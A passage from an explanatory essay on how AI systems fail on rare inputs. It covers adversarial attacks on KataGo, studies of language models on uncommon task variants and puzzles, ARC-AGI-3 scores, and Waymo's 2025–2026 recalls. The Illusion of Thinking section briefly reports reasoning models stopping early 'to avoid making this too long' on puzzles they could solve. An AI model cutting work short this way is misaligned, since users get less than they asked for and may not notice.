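Rings are very uncommon in normal games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in years of daily use by enthusiasts and professionals. A professional who uses KataGo to study an opening has little reason to worry about the weakness, and a rating based on ordinary games correctly describes the program's strength in those games. Wu had good reason to devote only a tiny share of KataGo's training to the problem, since more might have weakened its ordinary play.

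So the reply is right about ordinary play, and it also explains much of the weakness. KataGo learns from its own games, and good players seldom form rings, so its training gave it few chances to correct its misjudgment of them. For the same reason, the fault didn't show up in its results.

Whether the reply defends the program, though, depends on who is playing. The adversary sets up a ring in practically every game, including the ones it loses, and Pelrine could do it at will. He also showed that a person could still carry out the attack despite the later defences. On his third attempt with one of the new kinds of ring, he beat the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits a move. Another kind took him more than 20 attempts at only 512 visits, so some attacks had become much harder for a person to copy. He found the transformer the easiest to beat.

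Go programs can also play rare positions badly when no rings are involved. KataGo's developers had long known that it mishandled a notoriously complicated opening called the Flying Dagger, and they fixed this by adding positions from it to the training games. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer without those positions. They arranged three games against professionals to measure its strength, and it won two. In the third, Ryan Li played the Flying Dagger, and the program misplayed it and never caught up.

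## Language models: familiar problems in unfamiliar form

Large language models learn from far more varied examples than a Go program does, but early ones also failed on problems only slightly different from those they could solve. A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text, one token (a word, part of a word or a number) at a time. Developers train the network mostly on text from the internet, then train it further to follow instructions and, in recent models, to reason at length before answering. The trained model can decode ciphers, do sums and give directions, although nobody programmed methods for these tasks.

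A language model might have learned a general procedure for a task, or it might rely on rules of thumb. The two can give the same answers on ordinary problems but different answers when one detail of a familiar problem changes. For example, a person who can decode a message by moving each letter back 13 places in the alphabet can use the same procedure to move each letter back 12 places, but a model whose rules came from messages with a shift of 13 may fail.

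Three studies from 2023 and 2024 found that models relied heavily on such rules. Developers have since replaced those models, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more mixed.

### Common and rare versions of one task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which have a simple, exact method. For several tasks they compared a version that is common in internet text with a rare version that is no harder, or hardly any harder. These are some of GPT-4's results:

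| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a message by moving letters back | 3 places | 76% | 2 places | 2% |
| Make a word from a list of words | Join the first letters | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula to a number | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort a list of words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |

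When GPT-4 was asked to apply the common formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit to the number 328, it correctly answered 622.4. When asked to apply a different, less common formula to the same number, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

In the cipher task, GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with each of the shifts 1, 3 and 13, and under 3 per cent with any of the other 22 shifts. Those three are the most common on the internet. A shift of 1 is the textbook example, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. Difficulty can't explain the pattern, since a shift of 2 should be no harder than a shift of 3. As a check on the role of frequency, GPT-4 also sorted numbers into ascending and descending order, which are about equally common, and scored 82 and 80 per cent.

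The rarity of the answer mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was a jumble of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the candidate is as a piece of text. A perfect decoder would give every wrong candidate a fit of zero, so the second term would make no difference. Suppose an imperfect decoder gives the right but odd sentence a fit of 0.6 and a wrong but fluent one a fit of 0.1. If the fluent sentence is 20 times as common, the products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the wrong sentence scores higher. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should follow this pattern, not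 that the model carries out the calculation.

Errors of this kind are hard to notice from the output alone. One message, encoded with a shift of 12, should have been decoded as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The answer is good English, so a reader would have to decode the message to discover that it is wrong.

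McCoy and colleagues asked for most answers directly, and they acknowledge that telling a model to work step by step can raise its accuracy substantially. They claim only that rare versions are harder for these models, not that they are impossible. We can infer little about later models from the percentages, because a model that gets both versions right shows no gap. The pattern has some independent support, as McCoy and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues reached a compatible result the same year with different tasks, such as running Python code as if list numbering started at 1 instead of 0.

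### A rule of thumb for subtraction

Accuracy scores give only indirect evidence of how a model gets its answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the internal computations of four models as they solved arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B, their main example, treats each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it does not receive the separate digits that a child uses in column subtraction.

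To find which components mattered, the researchers recorded the network's activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They then copied one component's activity into the run on "226 − 68 =" and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the later layers were enough for most of the model's performance.

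One of these neurons, in layer 24, responds strongly when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. It responds to 226 − 68 and should respond in the same way to 300 − 140. When active, it raises the scores of the tokens from 150 to 180. For 226 − 68, these include the correct answer, 158, but also wrong answers such as 157 and 168. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as a particular last digit. The table shows in simplified form how such rules can combine. Each rule adds one point to every number it fits. The first rule is the real neuron's, and the other two illustrate types that the researchers found.

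| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The tens digit of the result is 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1** | **2** | **3** | **2** |

The rules pick out 158 only when their contributions are added together. Shannon's chess formula and Samuel's weighted sum worked in much the same way, except that a person had chosen their features.

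To check that the rules produced the answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy had been 95 per cent. It fell by an average of 29 percentage points, and by more on sums to which the corresponding rule applied. It did not fall further because other rules still favoured the right answer.

With all its neurons working, Llama3-8B got 97 per cent of additions right but only 84 per cent of multiplications. The sums it got wrong matched more neurons' rules on average than those it got right, but the neurons together added slightly less to the correct answer's score. Counting the matching rules would therefore not help predict a mistake.

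The sums used numbers up to 300, and the model had to give its answer in a single token. A model that writes out its working, or that processes numbers one digit at a time, may do arithmetic differently. Nikankin and colleagues also point out that they defined the types of rule themselves and could have missed patterns that people do not easily recognise.

### Taxi routes with detours

Researchers usually don't know exactly which examples a commercial model learned from. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training their own models on routes through Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or northeast. The researchers had a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street, which they never gave to the models.

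One model learned from 2.9 million shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Another learned from 91 million random walks, which took indirect routes to their destinations. On new pairs of points, 97 per cent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then forced detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. The table shows how many of the resulting routes were valid.

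| Chance of a detour at each turn | Model trained on shortest routes | Model trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of such trips would include at least one. About the same share failed, which suggests that one forced turn was often enough to make a trip fail. The model had learned from routes that never left the shortest path, so almost any position after a detour was unfamiliar.

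A common test had not revealed this, because nearly 100 per cent of the model's top predicted turns were legal. Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns, to show that such a high score can mean little. If each column holds 1,000 discs and play continues until the board is full, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random still makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time.

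The researchers found a similar contrast in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games failed immediately when they forced it away from its chosen moves, while a model trained on synthetic games played almost perfectly. Samuel's signature tables, which learned from master games, had a similar limitation.

Vafa and colleagues also tested commercial models on seating puzzles with three people. The clues "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" leave only one possible arrangement, and so do "A is in seat 1" and "C is in seat 3". The arrangement is the same in both cases, so a model should accept the same further statements after either pair. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave it full information, but scored only 0.21 out of 1 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike.

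In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, found streets running in impossible directions, and concluded that the model was far from recovering the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas replied in September 2026 with *World Modeling in Transformers*, which examined the network itself and found an accurate map inside it. In one test, they changed the internal signal for the taxi's position to indicate a different intersection next to the destination. The model then chose the correct turn from the new intersection in 93 per cent of 200 cases, and never did so without the change.

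By their account, this model fails because it loses track of where the taxi is. The signals for thousands of intersections overlap, and when the correct one weakens, the model may act as though the taxi were somewhere else. The risk is greatest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1 per cent of those in ordinary use and 5.4 per cent of those in one of Vafa and colleagues' tests. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of trips without an illegal turn in that test from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

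The reply corrects the original conclusion about the random-walk model but supports it for the shortest-route model, which failed so badly on detours. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the taxi's position from the random-walk model's network at 99.6 per cent of intersections, but from the shortest-route model's at only 12.7 per cent. They consider the training data the most important influence on what the models learned. Even a model with a correct map can take wrong turns if it loses track of the taxi's position.

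### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

By 2025 developers had trained models to produce long chains of reasoning before answering. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested several of these models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on puzzles that could be made larger or smaller under the same rules. A simulator checked every move in their answers.

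In the Tower of Hanoi, one of the four puzzles, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 and 8 disks need 255. Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help.

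Lawsen (2025) replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that most of the collapse came from the design of the tests. A written solution takes about 10 tokens a move, so the models' limit of 64,000 tokens allows for 12 disks at most. But accuracy collapsed before 9 disks, where a full solution needs only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In another user's replication, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

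Occasional errors in single moves could also account for much of the fall. If a model makes each move correctly 99.8 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will finish 5 disks in 94 per cent of attempts, 8 disks in 60 per cent and 10 disks in 13 per cent. This would help explain why supplying the method made no difference, since a model can have the right method and still make mistakes carrying it out.

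Lawsen's best evidence is that models could solve a much larger puzzle when asked for a program instead of a list of moves. He asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They wrote correct programs with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to measure the accuracy precisely. The result still shows that a model can supply a general procedure that it can't reliably carry out move by move. Such a program also avoids slips in listing the moves, provided the model has correctly understood which puzzle it is solving.

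The River Crossing puzzle is more relevant to rare problems. Several actors, each with an agent, must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is present. Lawsen points out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' answers as failures. Those cases should not count against the models. But neither a token limit nor an impossible puzzle explains why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs. That puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, and the model typically went wrong after about four, although it could complete more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

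Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web and so rarely appeared in the models' training data. They did not measure this, and the puzzle is a variant of the old missionaries and cannibals problem. Lawsen attributes such contrasts to how the puzzles are solved. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search among possible moves. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and both may be partly right.

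The Apple study also compared models on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that it was easier, but the models did worse. One possible reason is that the 2024 problems and their solutions were in the training data. If so, the models' scores on the 2024 exam partly measured familiarity with the problems. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two sets of problems may also have suited people and models differently.

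### Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

The best evidence that models can handle unfamiliar problems comes from a test designed to measure this. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation introduced a set of small interactive environments, like simple video games without instructions. The program has to explore, work out the goal and how the environment behaves, and plan its moves. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, so a model can't rely on facts it has read. According to its earlier technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation was building hundreds of environments that nobody had seen before.

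People could solve all the environments, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026. After the scores were revised in April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, at 0.50 per cent. In September the foundation reported 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The low starting scores matter, but so large a rise within six months is reason to reconsider any conclusion from the March results that language models cannot cope with novelty.

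The 62.7 per cent comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its chosen actions. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with another harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model retains from earlier in a game. The second figure may better reflect what the model can do with the right software, but only the first allows a fair comparison with other models. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which builds its own tasks from ARC-AGI-3 games, also controls how the tasks are presented. It treats a game with a changed description as a different environment and keeps the description fixed when comparing agents.

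Astra's score of 62.7 per cent also depends on efficiency, because the scoring compares the number of actions a program needs with the number people needed. A program can solve a game and still lose points for taking too many actions, so the score doesn't directly show how many games Astra failed to solve.

The score also doesn't show how Astra worked out its moves. It may have learned general methods of exploring or a much larger and better collection of rules of thumb. Developers have also known the format of the test since at least March and could have trained their models on similar games. Such practice can raise a score without helping much elsewhere, as with AlphaZero and chess fortresses. Nothing published about Astra's score shows whether this happened.

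The rise to 62.7 per cent is good evidence that newer models fail less often on unfamiliar problems, but it doesn't measure how often they give a wrong answer that looks right. A program in an ARC-AGI-3 environment can try an action, see what happens and change its plan, so it can discover many of its mistakes. Someone who asks a model to decode one message, or to advise on one unusual patient, usually gets a single answer and may have no way to check it. The foundation also used human testers to set the difficulty and did not search for the games on which Astra would do worst, whereas the Go researchers deliberately looked for KataGo's weaknesses.

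## Driverless cars: Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

A driverless car has to act within seconds, usually before anyone can check its software's output. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. She was crossing outside a crosswalk, and Uber's designers had not accounted for people who did that.

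The software instead kept changing its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and "other". It generally predicted that a moving vehicle or bicycle would keep to its lane and that an "other" object would stay still. Whenever the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then suppressed braking for one second, a delay that Uber had added because of false alarms. The operator behind the wheel, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at a phone.

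### Waymo and its recall filings

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has carried the public in driverless cars since 2020. Its software detects what is around the car, predicts how other road users will move and chooses what to do next. A mistake at any of these steps can put the car in the wrong place.

American law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that this applies even if the manufacturer has already repaired the defect. Waymo owns its cars and updates them wirelessly, so a recall seldom takes any off the road.

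The May 2025 recall in the NBC report followed at least seven low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024. The software had sometimes failed to detect thin barriers such as chains and gates. Waymo issued five more recalls by the end of November 2026.

| Recall | Filed | Cars | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses | Software update, completed 17 November 2025 |
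| 26E026 | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
| 26E035 | 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Software update, completed 29 June 2026 |
| 26E086 | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove in closed freeway lanes | No freeway service, with a final remedy to follow |
| 26E087 | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after an officer had signalled a stop | Software update, completed 6 November 2026 |

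The first three totals come from the filings and the last two from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Press reports often round the totals, so the flood recall also appears as "more than 3,000" cars. The totals cover different parts of the fleet. Recall 26E035, for example, left out cars that could not drive themselves on freeways.

Waymo wrote these filings itself. They are the best public account of what went wrong, but they are short, and outsiders can't check most of what they contain.

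### Stopped school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars detected these buses and stopped or slowed for them, but sometimes drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was out.

The cause was a conflict between two sensible rules. Waymo had programmed its cars to yield to school buses and also to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way.

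The rule about priority vehicles was already in the software but had not caused this behaviour until a release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and the new predictions made it more likely to treat the car as being in the way.

The filing doesn't include a formula, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the software assigns 6 penalty points to driving past a stopped school bus. It assigns waiting a penalty of 10 points multiplied by the probability that the car is blocking the bus. It then takes the action with the lower penalty.

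| Software | Probability that the car is blocking the bus | Penalty for waiting | Penalty for driving on | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the August release | 20% | 2 | 6 | Waits |
| August release | 80% | 8 | 6 | Drives on |
| After the repair | 80% | 0 | 6 | Waits |

The first two rows use the same two penalty rules but different predictions, and that difference alone reverses the action. Engineers who tested the new prediction method on its own might have seen nothing wrong with it. The repair stopped the software from putting the duty to clear the way above the duty to stay stopped for a school bus. The example represents this repair by setting the penalty for waiting to zero.

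The first case that Waymo later traced to this fault occurred on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove on. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and repaired all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The filing attributes 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault.

Waymo added that the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working while its cars passed the buses. But NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes a letter from the Austin school district about a car that drove past a bus just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

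The repair did not end the violations. The Austin district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The NTSB is investigating another incident in Austin, on 12 January 2026. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it.

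Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and violations lead to citations only if somebody records them. Waymo had linked only 12 citations to the conflict between its rules, while Austin alone counted 20, so its cars probably mishandled school buses for more than one reason.

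### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed the car and kept driving.

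Unlike the Uber software in Tempe, which had failed to work out what was in front of it, Waymo's software correctly identified the danger but responded to it badly. On faster roads, it could slow down for possibly impassable water without stopping. The filing does not explain why, but one plausible reason is that a car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind. Slowing down is a good compromise for a puddle, but it does not keep the car from losing control in deep water.

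The filing describes no change to this response. Instead, on the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive in certain weather and changed their maps to keep the cars off fast roads that were likely to flood. NHTSA later wrote to Waymo that the company still had to describe a final remedy.

This kind of restriction works only if someone can predict where it will flood. In May, after the restrictions took effect, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The new limits evidently did not cover every street that flooded.

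### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025. Its first reported problems with construction zones were in Phoenix, where its cars entered them once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. In all six cases, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software did not recognise ramp closure signs, and the car drove past them into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

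On 18 May, seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones that marked the closure. According to the filing, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. The filing does not assign a cause to each car.

The two causes need different repairs. A car that doesn't recognise the zone needs better detection, perhaps through training on more examples of cones and signs. Those examples would not help a car that recognises the zone but swerves into it to avoid something else, because that car needs a different ranking of dangers, as with the school buses.

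CBS News also spoke to Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo with his fiancée that May when it drove through a construction zone. He could see the signs, the lights and police in the distance, and he knew that something was wrong, but there was no driver to warn. He said that the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the highway.

Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks Waymo has struggled with details such as gaps between cones since it moved to a system that learns driving from examples instead of following engineers' rules (Clubic, *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*). In ordinary driving, a gap wide enough for a car is usually somewhere a car can go. If the software had learned to rely on that shortcut, it would fail where cones mark a closed lane.

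Koopman's explanation fits the events of 18 May, but he does not work for Waymo, and the filing neither confirms nor contradicts him. His explanation is less useful for the school buses, where the conflict involved a feature Waymo had deliberately designed.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. It promised software improvements in general terms in the first version of its NHTSA filing, dated 17 June, and described them in the amended version of 2 July. The new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them higher among freeway hazards and slows the car if it may already be inside one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned roadworks and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone.

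These measures address both causes and include a fallback in case they fail. Slowing down when the car may be in a construction zone is especially sensible because it reduces the danger without requiring the software to confirm the zone first.

### The return to the freeways

According to the amended filing, Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June 2026, four days before the last cars received the update. Public freeway service seems to have returned more slowly. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July, and Clubic describes it as gradual.

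The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers, drawing on the new recall documents, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Clubic reports that Waymo had tried to reduce this risk three days before the last three incidents by adjusting where its cars could drive. Waymo had repaired or restricted its freeway driving three times in 2026, and each time its cars still entered closed lanes afterwards.

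| Repair or restriction | Next reported entries |
|---|---|
| After Phoenix, April: better awareness of closures | 18 May: seven cars in the Bay Area |
| June recall: new software, better information on roadworks, remote help | 1 October to 6 November: eight incidents |
| 6 November: changes to where cars could drive | 9 November: three incidents |

This resembles the history of KataGo's defences, which dealt with the rings in its training games but not with new ones. Waymo had no adversary searching for its weaknesses, but road crews set out cones and signs in many different ways, and a large fleet will meet more of these arrangements every week. The resemblance may be superficial, because Waymo has not published how the autumn closures differed from those in the spring. The June repair may have prevented many entries into closed lanes, but we can't tell whether the rate of failure fell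 without knowing how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly.

Two incidents in early November led California to act. On 5 November, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

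Hogan was puzzled by the first traffic break he met, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. A driver can do that without knowing the manoeuvre's name or the reason for it, because a police car zigzagging with its lights on is an obvious sign that something is happening. People can therefore handle a traffic break by common sense. It also shows that a car can be dangerous without hitting anything, since the workers ahead rely on the police to keep traffic away.

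On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating its driverless cars on the state's freeways. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the DMV's statement that the entry near Burlingame happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

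Waymo then suspended freeway service in the rest of the country. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars stayed in service on other roads, and it planned to continue freeway testing with trained staff behind the wheel.

Recall 26E086 followed on 19 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a repair. Clubic explains why software that does well in cities may have more trouble on faster roads. At low speeds, the car can usually get out of a confusing situation by braking. With equally hard braking, a car at 100 kilometres an hour takes about 11 times as far to stop as one at 30. Asking a remote operator for help is also less useful, because the faster car travels nearly 140 metres in five seconds.

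### Police hand signals and a power cut

The second recall of 19 November, 26E087, followed a crash at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the most detailed account, dates the crash to 8 May 2026. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The intersection appeared clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

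AutoSpies, a car-enthusiast site, is not a strong source, but The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms the main point, that something had temporarily hidden the officer. A crash report published by NHTSA (2026) probably describes the same event. In Austin that May, a Waymo car stopped where police were directing traffic, then entered the intersection once the cross traffic had cleared. It slowed to yield to a car that an officer had directed to go, but that car struck the Waymo's front right side. The Waymo was moving at 8 miles per hour. Nobody reported an injury, but tow trucks removed both vehicles.

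The software had recognised the officer and followed the signal while the officer was in view, but it apparently did not treat the instruction as still in force once the officer was out of view. A human driver knows that an order to stop lasts until the officer gives another one, even if a truck passes in between. Uber's software had made a similar mistake in Tempe, when it discarded its record of Herzberg's movement each time it reclassified her. In both cases, the information the car needed had been available a few seconds earlier.

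Waymo began installing an update in mid-September, more than four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November, the same day one of its cars tried to pass the traffic break. The update concerned officers at intersections, and Waymo has not reported whether it also affects how cars respond to police on freeways.

A car can also cause trouble by being too cautious. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark and some Waymo cars stopped in the street. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut produced so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

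Asking a person for help is a form of abstention, and it is reasonable when one car meets one broken light. Waymo had planned for that case but not for hundreds of lights failing together. A single unusual event can affect much of a fleet at once, so a fallback that depends on a limited number of people may be unavailable when the cars most need it.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's overall crash record is good. In December 2025 NPR reported the company's figures for the cities where it operates, which showed that its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over the same distance, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By September 2026 Waymo was claiming 95 per cent fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers.

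Waymo has an interest in these numbers, but they have some outside support. NPR notes that the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, in separate analyses, also concluded that the cars were safer than human drivers. Waymo researchers, Kusano and colleagues, published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 that covered 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than for human drivers.

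A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling (cited in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year, but mainly because Waymo had many more cars there.

NHTSA put Waymo's total at 100 million miles by July 2025, growing by 2 million a week. At that rate it would have reached about 240 million by mid-November 2026, and probably more, since the fleet has grown. That distance is large enough to take seriously, but deaths are too rare on American roads for it to give a precise comparison of fatal crashes.

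The comparison counts only crashes, which is its main weakness for judging the recalls. The school-bus violations and the closed-lane incidents of the autumn caused no crashes, so they did not affect Waymo's crash rate. They were also rare per mile. Waymo received its 12 linked citations over about seven weeks, while its cars drove roughly 14 million miles. That is one citation for every 1.2 million miles, a distance that someone driving 12,000 miles a year would take a century to cover.

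The risk to a child getting off a bus, though, depends on how often a Waymo fails to stay stopped when it meets a school bus, and nobody has published that rate. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do before it decided on the recall, but the filing does not give the figure. Waymo's cars may have been better than people at this even before the repair.

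Most of Waymo's miles were also on city streets. Its cars used freeways for only about a year, in some of its areas and with long interruptions, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how safe they are there. Some of the miles were also driven with earlier software. One release introduced the school-bus fault after more than 100 million miles, and the record of earlier versions could not have predicted it.

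The crash figures are good evidence that a passenger crossing a city in a Waymo is less likely to be in a serious crash than with a typical human driver, but much weaker evidence about the risk to road crews. To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show the California DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and more safe miles on city streets would not show that.

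## What the failures have in common, and why average accuracy hides them

The cases, from Samuel's checkers program to Waymo's recalls, span almost seventy years and very different techniques. In each, a program that did well on ordinary inputs had a weakness that its usual results did not show.

| Programs | What was missing or wrong | How people found it | Warning from the program | Result of the repair |
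|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | The reasons behind masters' moves, and positions that masters avoid | Players below master strength steered games towards the weakness | None | Samuel's improved tables did not remove it |
| Chess | Consequences beyond the search limit; fortresses | Berliner analysed how programs searched; others composed hard positions | None that the programs used | Deeper search made the first problem rare but left many fortresses |
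| Medicine | Death and the course of an illness (MYCIN); the treatment behind a low death rate (pneumonia networks) | McCarthy entered a cholera case; researchers read the rules of a simpler program | None | Nobody extended MYCIN to cholera; a readable model allowed a correction for asthma and exposed similar patterns |
| Go | The danger to ring-shaped groups | Researchers trained a program to attack KataGo | None until just before the capture | New kinds of ring beat all three defences |
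| Language models | A procedure that also works on rare versions of a task | Researchers changed one detail of familiar tasks | Usually none | Newer models do far better on unfamiliar games, but those scores don't measure silent errors |
| Driverless cars | The right response to some school buses, floods and closed lanes | Cars made the mistakes on public roads | The software detected some of the hazards but drove on | Cars entered closed lanes again after each of three repairs or restrictions |

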